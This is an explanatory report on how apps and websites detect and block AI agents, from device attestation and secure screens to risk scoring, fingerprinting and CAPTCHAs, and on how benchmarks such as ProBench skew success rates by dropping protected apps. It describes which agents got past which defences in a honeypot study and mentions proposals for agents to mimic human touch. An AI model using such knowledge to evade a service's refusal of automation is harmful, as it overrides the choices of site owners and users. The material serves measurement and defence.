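# Bot detection in apps and its effect on benchmarks of AI agents

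## How agents that use apps are tested

*ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 34 phone apps, after excluding every app with bot detection, meaning any method a service uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program. The scores therefore don't show how the same systems would perform on the excluded apps.

An AI agent carries out a task by tapping, scrolling and typing in an app or website, towards a goal that someone has given it in ordinary language. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They usually report the success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent completes under that rule. Many popular apps and websites detect and block automated use, and benchmark developers often leave those apps out. This matters to anyone who uses a success rate to predict what an agent will manage on their own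 phone.

### A test run, step by step

*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) includes 340 tasks for phone agents, a few of them in the food-delivery app Deliveroo. In the easiest Deliveroo task, the agent has to bring up the search results for McDonald's. In the hardest, it must also open a restaurant's page, add one small and two medium portions of fries to the basket, and open the basket to confirm.

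At the start of a run, a control program on a computer captures the phone's screen and sends the agent the screenshot, the wording of the task and a record of what the agent has done so far. Some agents get a structured text list of the screen's buttons and labels instead of the screenshot, and others get both. The agent replies with a single action. In ProBench, it can tap a point on the screen, swipe, type, press enter, go back, wait for a slow page, or declare the task complete. The control program turns the reply into a command for the phone, then captures the screen again. This repeats until the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of steps; Yang and colleagues allowed 15. Agents that use websites go through much the same loop in a browser.

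Then a judge has to decide whether the agent did the task. A person can check the screenshots accurately, but this is slow and expensive, so benchmark builders have tried to automate it. Chen and colleagues first had people do each single-app task and note the words that must appear on the last screen if the task succeeds. A program searches the agent's screenshots for those words and passes only the runs that contain them to a language model that can also read images, which makes the final decision. Measured against human judges, this method reached an F1 score (a measure that falls with both false successes and missed ones) of 90.5%. A different method, for tasks that span several apps, reached 84.5%.

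The last screen doesn't always show whether an agent did the task correctly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. It may reach a confirmation page for a wireless mouse without ever sorting the results by price, and a judge who sees only that page will pass it. For tasks like this, they also gave their judge, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, a written record of the agent's steps. People who checked the judge's decisions agreed with 96.0% of those that needed only the last screen. For decisions that also needed the record, they agreed with 89.7% or 94.1%, depending on which of two methods produced it. The judge alone can therefore add several percentage points of error to a success rate. The scoring rule also affects results. One small model, UI-R1-E-3B, scored zero on ProBench because it never declared a task complete, even when it had done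 the task correctly.

### Recorded screens, simulated software and live services

The cheapest tests use recorded screens instead of a working app. Someone carries out the task once and saves the screenshots, and the agent has to name the right next action for each. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), a study of phone agents under attack, describes such tests as efficient and convenient but poor at assessing real interaction. They are easy to repeat because every agent sees the same screens. But there is usually more than one way through an app, and *APPSim-Bench* (2026) points out that comparing an agent's actions with one recorded path makes it hard to score an agent that takes another valid path. These tests also can't show whether an agent would notice an error and recover, because each screen comes with a correct history of earlier steps.

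Simulated or self-hosted software responds to the agent's actions. The testers run either an open-source app or a copy built for the purpose, and they control its data. They can reset the app after each run and check its internal records to see whether an order exists, instead of judging from screenshots. However, these tests are less realistic. Interactive benchmarks that check an app's internal state have relied on open-source apps and those that come with a phone because, according to *APPSim-Bench*, testers often cannot access the internal state of commercial apps. Chen and colleagues note that system and Google apps often lack the advertisements and pop-ups found in other software, and Yang and colleagues note that open-source apps still differ in design from mainstream ones.

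A live benchmark runs on real services as they are on the day of the test. *AndroidDaily* (2026), for example, has 350 tasks in 94 heavily used apps. No other kind of test comes closer to what a user would experience, and none is harder to repeat, since menus, prices and advertisements change between one run and the next. The testers cannot see the company's own records, so they fall back on human judges or on a model. They also have to stop short of real consequences. In GraceBench, the benchmark that *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) introduces, no run goes as far as a payment, an order or a change to an account. (The Deliveroo task ends at the basket as well.)

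An outside company can block the agent only when the test runs on a live service. A recorded screen has no way to log the agent out, and testers who host their own software have no reason to block it.

### Emulators and real phones

Interactive phone tests run on either a phone or an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. Chen and colleagues could run up to eight emulators at once on a machine with 24 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. They could load each one from a snapshot, a saved state that holds the installed apps, login details and settings, so that every agent started from the same point on the device. Loading a snapshot does not undo changes stored on the company's servers, however. If an agent has subscribed to a channel, somebody has to unsubscribe by hand after each cycle of tests.

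Real phones cost more than emulators because a laboratory needs a separate device for each parallel run, but they are closer to what users have. Yang and colleagues used an emulator for 14 English-language apps and a physical Android phone for 20 Chinese ones. They cleared each app's history by hand before every run on either device.

Testers can reach a live service from an emulator or a physical phone, but the choice affects which apps they can test. Some apps do not run on emulators, and others can detect when they are running on one. A benchmark that uses only emulators therefore leaves out part of the app market.

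### Blocked runs and two success rates

A blocked run is a test run that ends or cannot continue because the service refused automated use. For example, a delivery app might detect an agent and log it out a few taps into a dinner order. A protected app is one whose bot detection, or some other measure against automation, is strong enough to stop some test runs, though not necessarily all. The same app might shut out an emulator but work normally on a real phone.

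Suppose a person sends an agent to place one order on each of five delivery apps. Four let it in, and it completes three of the orders. The fifth logs it out. *Reachable success* is the success rate on the apps that let the agent in, which here is three out of four, or 75%. *Overall success* is the success rate on all the apps the person wanted the agent to use, counting refusals as failures, which here is three out of five, or 60%. A researcher who wants to know how well the agent reads screens and plans will mostly care about reachable success, while the person ordering will care about overall success.

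If the testers drop the fifth app before they begin, their results won't show that it blocks the agent, and they will publish a success rate of 75%. Unless they also publish what they dropped, nobody else can work out that the rate is 60% with the fifth app included.

The dinner example is realistic. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao Phone Assistant, an agent on certain Nubia phones that reads the screen and taps on the owner's behalf. In October 2026 the assistant's team published a list of apps whose developers had declined to let it operate them. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reported 151 apps, and FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026) reported 155 a few days later. The list includes the food-delivery apps Meituan and Ele.me, according to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. The phone's owner can still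 install these apps and order by hand, but the agent is not allowed to operate them.

That case was clearly a refusal, but the cause is often less clear, and a tester may not be able to tell a refusal from a fault. Yicai Global also describes how, in December 2025, users found that the messaging app WeChat closed unexpectedly when the assistant ran it. A WeChat representative said that the company had taken no specific action and that existing security controls might be responsible. In September 2026, owners of a newer phone were logged out of the game Honor of Kings, although the assistant's team said that the assistant had performed no operations there. The cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October.

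### Why services refuse automation

The Doubao list doesn't include the apps' reasons for refusing access. In *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, published by the business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) suggested likely reasons by type of app: private messages on social platforms, payments and refunds in shopping and delivery, identity checks at banks, and cheating in competitive games. Some companies have given their own reasons.

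Banks worry about fraud and mistaken payments. A manager at a city bank in eastern China, quoted by FintecDaily, named the safety of customers' funds, leaks of sensitive data and unclear liability as the main concerns. In the same article, Liu Xingliang, who heads the internet research institute DCCI, says a person can usually redo a wrong tap, but a transfer or share trade is hard to reverse. The bank also has to judge whether a transaction reflects what the customer wants, and its existing controls may not recognise that someone else is acting for the customer. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts on security grounds, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that a server deals with the agent and can no longer see the user behind it, as the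 network company Cloudflare describes in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). A bank may therefore struggle to tell a customer's legitimate request from theft.

In November 2026, the encrypted messaging app Signal, citing privacy, began to block AI assistants from taking screenshots of conversations on iPhones and Android phones. The block is on by default, but users can switch it off. Meredith Whittaker, who runs Signal, said that agents often scan what is on the screen and may upload private text to outside servers (SC Media, *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages*, 2026). Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomed the change on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

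Scraping, the bulk copying of a site's content by software, is an older complaint. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) notes that sites trying to block scrapers can also block agents by mistake. Some sites object to unpaid use. Yelp admits only agents whose makers pay for its data licensing programme, according to the report that Slashdot quotes. Automated visitors also take up server capacity, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that they make up more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network. Cloudflare has an interest in this figure because it sells site owners tools to block or charge such visitors, but it is also well placed to measure the traffic.

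The evidence on advertising is thinner. Iain (2026) writes in a personal blog post, *The path to an agent-first web*, that websites earn money from human attention, and a program that goes straight to the checkout gives them little of it. Another blog post, *Don't block AI agents* (2024), accepts this for older scrapers, which had no money to spend, but argues that agents react to what they read and could be a better audience for advertisements than people are. Both are opinion pieces, and we can only guess how much lost advertising income affects any company's decision to block agents.

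It is easier to see companies acting to control the customer relationship. When Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent Muse in September 2026, it cited security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who will own the shopping experience once agents do the buying. eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents", according to AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*. 吕 interprets the refusals by DeepSeek and Kimi, two AI apps on the Doubao list that have their own users, as a matter of competition. Meta has reached agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites. These retailers evidently accept automation depending on whose agent it is and on what terms. This is awkward for anyone building a benchmark, because an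 app may allow one company's agent but block another's.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led ProBench in 2025 with a success rate of 40.1%. Newer models would probably do better, but a higher score on the same set of apps would still not measure performance on apps outside it, such as those that refuse agents. The missing apps are unlikely to be obscure, since most of the apps on the Doubao list rank near the top of the download charts, according to 界面新闻.

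## How apps and websites detect and refuse automated use

A service can refuse an agent at several levels, from the phone's hardware to the terms of use. Some measures require the company to detect the agent first, by collecting signs that a program is in control. Others work without detection, such as blocking all screenshots, which stops agents that rely on them.

### The device

Device attestation is a signed statement from the phone's system about whether an app is running on a genuine, unmodified device. Google provides it for Android through the Play Integrity API. The app requests a verdict, and the app company's server checks that the verdict belongs to that request, then decides whether to go ahead.

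According to *Integrity verdicts*, in Google's Android Developers documentation, Play Integrity gives a phone its standard label only if it is a genuine device that Google has certified. On Android 13 and later, the phone's hardware must also prove that the bootloader, which starts the operating system, is locked and that the phone has loaded a certified version of Android. An emulator that doesn't pass the checks gets an empty verdict, as does a rooted phone, whose operating system someone has taken full control of. Google has a separate label for approved emulators, but only for apps released on Google Play Games for PCs. BlackBerry warns developers who use its software that apps cannot run on an Android emulator while Play Integrity is on, because attestation will fail.

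Apple's equivalent, App Attest, relies on a cryptographic key. The app creates the key in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware, and asks Apple to certify it, according to Apple's *DCAppAttestService*. The app can then attach a signed statement to any request it sends to its developer's server. App Attest needs a physical device and doesn't work in the Simulator that developers use to imitate an iPhone, according to A-SIT Plus' *iOS DeviceCheck / App Attest Deep Dive*. Apple's *isSupported* says iPhone apps running on a Mac can't use it either.

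These checks don't establish whether a person is holding the phone. They would reject a person using an emulator but could accept an agent on an ordinary certified phone. Apple's *DeviceCheck* cautions that App Attest can't reliably identify a device with a compromised operating system, and recommends using the result as part of a wider risk assessment.

Google offers one check that comes closer to detecting agents. It lets a developer find out whether other apps on the phone have permission to view the screen or control the device, but it leaves out accessibility services that Google has verified. These services help people with disabilities use a phone. Android Developers' *Overview of the Play Integrity API* suggests that an app could ask the user to disable or uninstall screen-capturing software before opening a sensitive function.

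The agent sees only what the company chooses to display, such as an error message or a login that keeps failing, and not the verdict itself. In a benchmark that uses emulators, tasks in an app that requires the standard label will fail on every run, no matter how good the agent is. They will also fail on a real phone if the laboratory has rooted it.

### The screen

Android lets developers mark a window as secure, and the operating system then blocks screenshots of it for everyone. Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* recommends this for apps such as banking apps and password managers, partly because fraudsters use screen-sharing software to watch their victims.

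An agent that takes a screenshot of a protected window gets a blank image. It may then tap in the wrong place or give up, and in the record of the run this will look much like an ordinary mistake. A judge that works from the same screenshots can't see the window either, so the testers may not be able to tell whether the agent finished the task.

The version of Android affects what remote testers can see of an app's protected screens. Micro Focus' *Android secure layout*, a guide to software for testing phones remotely, explains that these screens still appear in the remote view on Android 8 to 11. On Android 12 and 13 a warning replaces them, and from Android 14 only the protected parts are missing. Two laboratories using different versions of Android could therefore test the same agent on the same app and get different results.

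Some agents use a structured text list of what is on the screen, which Android provides to accessibility services. Since Android 16, developers have also been able to mark part of a screen as sensitive, which prevents apps that have the accessibility permission but haven't declared themselves accessibility tools from reading or operating that part. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) recommends this for login pages, payment screens and anything that displays personal or financial data. The measure is meant to stop malware that reads passwords and taps buttons, but it would also block an agent with the same permission, so a shopping agent might work well until it reached the payment page.

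Google has stricter rules for phones in Advanced Protection Mode, a setting that Android Authority describes as intended for people at high risk of attack. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) reports that these rules reserve the accessibility interface for apps whose main purpose is accessibility, which excludes automation apps and password managers. The rules shouldn't affect a test on a phone with ordinary settings.

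Signal's November 2026 change, by contrast, was aimed at AI agents from the start. Klosowski explains that it responds to features that let phones' built-in assistants read the screen, which Google calls Intelligent Screen Context and Apple calls Onscreen Awareness. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, says the app prevents all screenshots on iOS 27, while on Android it blocks the capture when it can detect that an AI assistant is trying to read the screen. Keverenge (2026), in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning*, notes that the protection also stops people from taking their own screenshots.

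Signal took a similar step in 2025, when Microsoft's Recall feature began storing regular screenshots on Windows 11. Signal said at the time that a screenshot of its desktop app shows nothing when the protection is on. It hasn't been able to extend the new measures to Apple's macOS. Whittaker says the companies behind the main operating systems don't give developers an easy way to keep AI out without badly damaging the app for its users. Signal's engineers spent months investigating how the assistants get their data because the documentation was so poor.

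Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete because an assistant may be able to reach messages without a screenshot. She also wants tools to restrict agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse, which often work through accessibility settings. Test results on Signal may therefore depend on how the agent reads the screen and whether it runs on a phone or a laptop. A laboratory that tests agents on Signal would have to report whether it left the default setting on, because most users will probably leave it on.

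The makers of operating systems also influence how much access an outside agent gets. In August 2026, Kleidermacher and Liderman argued on Google's behalf, in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, that European Commission measures would undermine Android's security by requiring it to give downloaded AI agents deep access to the system. Google also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its own assistant, Gemini, can already order food and book rides in other companies' Android apps.

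### The account

A company can judge the account as well as the device. It may check whether the login comes from a familiar phone, how long the account has existed and its recent activity. Risk scoring combines signals like these into an estimate of how likely the activity is to be fraudulent or automated. If the score exceeds a threshold, which the company sets and rarely publishes, the service may send a login code to the owner, ask for an identity check or end the session. Test accounts may get higher risk scores because they are often new and may log in from several devices in a short time.

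Several apps blocked ByteDance's Doubao Phone Assistant within days of its launch on December 1, 2025. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes an official video of the assistant comparing prices across shopping apps and booking restaurants. It could operate some of China's largest services, including Taobao, JD.com and the restaurant guide Dianping. But by December 4, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) had reported that WeChat displayed a message about an abnormal "login environment" and logged users out when they ran it through the assistant. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank asked users to disable the assistant before continuing.

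The technology outlet 极客公园 reports in *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) that users of other apps, including Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and the ticket seller Damai, met login errors, repeated checks that they were human, or crashes. One early buyer, Chen Tang, told Tech Edition (2025) that he could still log in by hand, but apps limited or flagged his accounts once the assistant tried to take control.

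A tester would find the banks' warnings the easiest of these to interpret, because the banks named the AI tool as the problem. Other companies' intentions are less clear. Lawfare says Taobao and the payment service Alipay blocked the phone, while WeChat denied blocking it deliberately.

ByteDance then limited the assistant's automated operation in finance apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity. The company also says that the assistant doesn't make payments or complete identity checks for its user. Some tasks would therefore fail because the agent's developer had ruled them out, even if the app allowed them.

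### Behaviour

Companies can also look at how a visitor behaves. A person's taps vary in position and duration, and their swipes speed up and slow down. Software may deliver a tap as a single point with no movement. An agent may pause for several seconds while its model chooses an action, then carry it out instantly. Websites can check similar signals, such as cursor movement and typing rhythm. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a security specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), links the Doubao warnings to the assistant's simulated taps.

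A study by Wang and colleagues suggested that behavioural analysis was a stronger signal for detecting agents than browser fingerprinting alone. The study, discussed in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026), included ChatGPT Agent, BrowserUse, Claude and Skyvern, all of which can operate websites. Some researchers have proposed that phone agents should imitate human touch, which raises ethical problems.

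The company's risk system checks whether behaviour looks automated, but it doesn't report to the agent which movement looked wrong. It presents a challenge or logs the agent out, often partway through a task, because behaviour takes time to observe. Benchmarks are especially likely to trigger it because they repeat similar tasks many times, which gives the system a lot of similar behaviour to compare.

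### The network and the browser

Every visitor to a website arrives from an internet address, and reputation services record who runs each address and whether it has a history of abuse. Addresses in datacentres look suspicious because few people browse from them. An agent that runs in its maker's cloud may therefore start with a worse reputation than one on the user's own laptop.

Fingerprinting uses technical traits to identify the type of visitor. When a program opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods and options it supports. The contents and order of that list depend on the software, so the server can often recognise the program from it. Once the page has loaded, a script can collect more details, such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. Detection systems look for combinations that ordinary computers rarely have,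 and for details that contradict each other.

A site's owner may decide whether to refuse automated visitors, or leave the decision to a provider such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare was serving 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite, so a change to its detection rules could affect a large part of the web at once. An agent identified as automated may get an error page, a challenge, or a page that never finishes loading.

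These checks make test results depend on where the laboratory is. Fayolle and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode, which is meant to challenge suspicious traffic, let even very simple scraping programs through. It blocked only traffic from known datacentres, and the researchers think their university addresses had a good enough reputation to avoid being blocked. The same programs might have failed if run from a rented server.

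### Challenges

A CAPTCHA is a challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Early versions used distorted text, and later ones used pictures or small games. Software can now solve many of these easily with machine learning, so newer systems rely more on fingerprinting and behaviour and may only ask the visitor to tick a box. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle and assesses visitors from signals such as cursor movements and browsing history. Cloudflare's Turnstile also examines the browser in the background.

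Proof-of-work requires the visitor's computer to solve a calculation before the page opens. The calculation takes very little computing time for one visitor, but the time adds up for a program copying millions of pages. Proof-of-work is therefore a sensible defence against scraping but a poor one against agents, which usually visit only a few pages and already run a full browser that can do the calculation.

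Failed challenges are especially hard for testers to classify because challenges partly measure ability. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiments, one version of Claude for Chrome found the right place to click on a Prosopo CAPTCHA but failed to click there. A tester could reasonably count this as a refusal by the site or as a failure by the agent. A benchmark can avoid the question by excluding every site with a CAPTCHA, but it then omits a situation that users' agents will meet.

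### Stated rules

Other measures set rules for software without blocking it. A website's robots.txt file lists the parts of the site that automated visitors should avoid, and each program's developer decides whether to respect it. Terms of use also rely on developers and users to comply, although a company may sue to enforce them. Tencent Games forbids unauthorised third-party software in its games, according to 吕. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI agent that shopped for users, alleging a breach of Amazon's terms. Perplexity replied that people have the right to choose their own AI tools.

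An agent may not notice these rules, and the test can run normally. The people running the benchmark have to decide whether they should test on the service.

The list of apps that refuse the Doubao assistant also comes from a stated rule. When ByteDance released the consumer version in September 2026, it introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, which lets developers declare whether the assistant may operate their apps. According to Yicai Global, they can set different permissions for particular pages and actions. For the first 30 days, the assistant was to operate only third-party apps whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually open access to apps whose developers had not refused, depending on the risk. An app's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that its developer agreed.

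Of the 155 apps that refused the assistant, 114 were linked to Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou or Meituan, according to 极客公园. If one of these companies changed its policy, dozens of apps could become available to it at once.

A 2026 report by Chinese state television, *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (央视新闻), compares the protocol to robots.txt. In it, Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says that apps' security systems often mistake agents acting with a user's permission for malicious cheating tools. A common way to declare permissions would let developers settle this in advance. But the protocol belongs to ByteDance, which has promised only that its own assistant will respect refusals. Researchers can't tell from the list whether the same apps would stop a different agent.

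### Nine defences compared

Most of the evidence so far comes from incidents and companies' own descriptions. Fayolle and colleagues compared defences directly by setting up ten honeypot sites, which are websites built to attract and study automated visitors. Nine of the sites each had a different defence or combination of defences, and one had none.

The experiments ran from January to May 2026 and covered 12 tools. Three were simple programs that download pages, three were conventional tools for automating a browser with a script, and six were AI web agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. The researchers used some of the agents with several models or settings, which gave 16 configurations in all. For most tools, a successful visit meant filling in a short form and submitting it with a code that changed each time the page loaded. Crawl4AI, which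 is mainly a scraping tool, only had to report the code. The researchers also visited the sites by hand and got through every defence.

| Defence | Older tools stopped (of 6) | Agent configurations stopped (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| robots.txt | 1 | 0 |
| Filter on the name a program gives for itself | 1 | 0 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 3 | 6 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 6 | 12 (including 2 timeouts) |
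| Anubis proof-of-work | 3 | 0 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 6 | 2 |
| Cloudflare Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Prosopo and Anubis together | 6 | 12 |
| robots.txt, name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's two bot settings together | 6 | 6 |

Turnstile stopped every older tool but only two of the agent configurations. Proof-of-work stopped the three simple programs, which could not run the calculation, but none of the agents. The robots.txt file stopped only the scraper Scrapy, which obeys such files by default. Prosopo's CAPTCHA was the most effective single defence against agents. It stopped 12 configurations, and the combination that included it stopped the same 12. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome each got past every defence in at least one configuration.

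Some failures involved no explicit refusal. Turnstile left ChatGPT Agent on a page that kept checking the browser, and the agent either gave up or tried something else. The researchers suspect that details in the agent's requests caused the delay. In an ordinary benchmark, the screenshots would show an agent stuck on a loading page.

The researchers also tested whether a site could tell the visitors apart. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on the technical traits of 1,370 visits by people, agents and conventional automation tools. It was right 59.6% of the time using only the internet address and network provider, 45.4% using only the opening message of the encrypted connection, 93.1% using only browser traits, and 99.3% using all three. Every agent was distinguishable from the human visitors and from the other agents. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern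 were the easiest to distinguish because they run in fixed environments. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always had the same unusual screen size. It also identifies itself openly in its requests. Settings meant to hide agents often made them easier to detect because they introduced inconsistencies.

The classifier's accuracy would probably be lower on a busy public website. The human visits came from the researchers' two Linux machines, using Chrome and Firefox, so the data did not include the variety of devices that real visitors use. The data also left out 61 visits, 40 of them by BrowserUse, that Cloudflare had blocked before they reached the researchers' servers.

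The results show that detection and refusal are separate steps, because the classifier could identify agents that the defences had let through. A site that can recognise ChatGPT Agent might block it, charge it for access or let it book a train ticket.

### Barriers that catch agents by accident

Many of the measures that stop agents were introduced before agents existed or for another purpose. Device attestation protects companies against fraud and modified apps, and secure windows protect passwords. But Signal's change, the banks' warnings about the Doubao assistant and Cloudflare's Block AI Bots setting target AI directly.

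The Honor of Kings logouts of September 2026, which came with a warning about an abnormal device environment, were probably accidental. *“全球首款AI智能体手机”玩不了《王者荣耀》* (白壳, 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, describes how a reporter from another outlet tested the same model of phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. The reporter logged in normally and played by hand, with the assistant's control of the phone switched off, but the game soon issued a ban for using "third-party auxiliary tools".

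白壳 concludes that the anti-cheating system was reacting to what the phone could do. The assistant is built into the operating system and can read the screen and simulate taps even when the user has turned automated control off. Cheating software has the same abilities. An unnamed source told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that the game's security policies had been in place for some time and that the company had not adjusted them for this phone. 白壳's explanation fits the evidence, but Tencent hasn't confirmed it. Its customer service said that, for security reasons, it could not fully explain the detection rules.

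If 白壳 is right, installing an agent on a phone could affect a test before the agent acts. Testers could check for this by having a person do the same task by hand on the same phone. If the person gets blocked too, the result is weak evidence of how the agent behaves.

The cause of a barrier also affects how long it is likely to last. 白壳 suggests, as a short-term solution, that the game's security team add the phone model to a list of approved devices. A company that objects to agents in principle, or wants to charge them for access, has no reason to approve the device.

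### Absolute and intermittent barriers

Some barriers stop every run, while others stop only some. Attestation can stop every run because it depends on properties of the device that don't change between runs. If a company's server requires Google's standard label, an emulator without it will fail every time. Blank screenshots are similarly predictable on a given version of the app and operating system.

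Risk scoring may block an agent on one visit and not another because its inputs keep changing. During the day, the agent's network address may change or its account may become unusually active. If its score was already close to the threshold, a small change could get it blocked. In the honeypot study, one BrowserUse configuration passed robots.txt, the name filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's bot settings separately, but failed when they were combined. The combination may have been stricter, or the result may have varied between visits.

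A company can also respond flexibly to an absolute signal. Google advises developers against simply allowing or denying access, because attackers can replicate that more easily. The server might instead allow a request with limits, or ask for a CAPTCHA first. An emulator with an empty verdict could therefore be blocked from one app but able to use most of another. This makes blocked runs harder to score, since the agent may complete some tasks in an app and not others.

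Testing itself can raise the risk score. Google can tell a developer how many verdicts an app has requested on a device in the past hour. Ten or fewer standard requests count as the lowest level of activity. More than 50 count as the highest, which may be a sign of automation. A laboratory that runs the same app repeatedly could reach the higher levels even if its agents do nothing unusual.

Resetting a phone between runs doesn't necessarily remove the effects of earlier runs. Google lets an app store three yes-or-no values about a device on Google's servers, where they remain even if the app is reinstalled or the device is reset. A company can use these values to mark a device it considers abusive. If one agent gets a phone marked, the app may block the next agent tested on it for something the first agent did. Testers who always run their agents in the same order could then mistake this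 effect for a difference in ability.

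## How protected apps drop out when a benchmark is built

The simplest way for testers to avoid these barriers is to choose apps without them. Yang and colleagues did this openly when they built ProBench, and they started from a published list, so readers can work out much of what they left out.

### Half the apps removed

The list came from SPA-Bench, which Chen and colleagues built from commonly used apps and some that earlier studies had tested. Yang and colleagues removed English-language apps that would not run on a virtual device, such as an emulator. They also removed apps in either language that had bot detection or another defense against automation.

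| Language | Apps on SPA-Bench's list | Kept in ProBench | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39 | 14 | 25 | 64% |
| Chinese | 29 | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| Both | 68 | 34 | 34 | 50% |

The English apps were about twice as likely as the Chinese apps to be dropped, but this doesn't show that they are better protected, because only the Chinese apps ran on a physical phone. An app that refused emulators but worked normally on a phone would have failed the test if it was English but could have passed if it was Chinese.

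The paper gives no count of how many apps each rule removed. Only the rule about anti-automation applied to the Chinese apps, so if Yang and colleagues used no other criteria, all nine missing Chinese apps had some such mechanism. The rule could have removed anywhere from none to all of the 25 missing English apps. In total, then, it removed between 9 and 34 apps, or 13% to 50% of the list.

SPA-Bench may help narrow that range. Chen and colleagues needed physical phones for most of their Chinese tasks, but for English tasks they needed them only for some in WhatsApp and OneNote. They mention limits on logging in from several devices and problems with the emulator's version of Android. If ProBench's emulator behaved the same way, the emulator rule would explain only two of the 25 missing English apps, and anti-automation would probably explain many of the rest. But the apps may have changed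 between the two studies, and the emulators may have had different settings.

### Which apps disappeared

Comparing Yang and colleagues' list of English tasks with SPA-Bench's list shows which apps were dropped. Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and WhatsApp are missing, as are the shopping apps eBay and Temu, the travel apps Booking.com and Expedia, the ride-hailing app Bolt, and the food delivery app Deliveroo.

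Of the 14 remaining apps, eight are Google apps or basic phone tools (Calculator, Chrome, Clock, Gmail, Google Maps, Google Play, Settings and YouTube) and six come from other companies (Amazon, Airbnb, Yelp, Spotify, the sports app ESPN and the Merriam-Webster dictionary). ProBench kept eight of the 13 Google apps and phone tools on SPA-Bench's English list, but only six of the 26 apps from other companies. Other companies' share of the English apps therefore fell from two-thirds to less than half.

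Contacts, Files and Calendar are also missing, although they are unlikely to have bot detection and similar apps run on emulators in other benchmarks. They may have been left out because ProBench's English tasks mostly involve looking something up, while people use these apps mainly to create and organise things. This is a guess, but if it is right, some apps disappeared for reasons unrelated to protection, and anti-automation removed fewer than 34.

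The missing Chinese apps are harder to identify because there is no full list of the ones that stayed. SPA-Bench's Chinese apps include WeChat, Taobao, Meituan and Ele.me, which all later blocked ByteDance's phone assistant, but readers can't check whether these were among the nine apps that Yang and colleagues removed. One of the paper's examples of a failed task comes from the payment service Alipay, so that app stayed. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Ant Group, which owns Alipay. Alipay reportedly blocked ByteDance's phone later, so other teams may not have the same access.

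Other apps were absent before the filtering began. SPA-Bench's list has no bank and no game in either language, although banks and competitive games are among the services most likely to object to automation. Chen and colleagues don't give protection as a reason for this. But they checked that people could complete the tasks on different phones and Android versions, which would tend to discourage them from choosing apps that often failed. They also say that some apps are hard to operate on emulators, and that they plan to design tasks that are easier to run. A later version could therefore include fewer protected apps, even without a rule against them.

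### What the agents found difficult

Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. These are well behind the models available at the end of 2026. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet completed no tasks, mainly because they could not specify accurately where to tap. On the Airbnb home page, for instance, Claude repeatedly missed the search box.

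Yang and colleagues compared performance across types of app using the best model from each of three groups: Gemini 2.5 Pro for proprietary models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B for general open-source models, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B for models trained specifically to operate screens. The agents generally did best on productivity tools and system apps, and worst on social and lifestyle apps. The researchers attribute the difference to app design, because social and lifestyle apps refresh their content often and scatter information across the screen, with unlabelled icons, folding panels and pop-up advertisements.

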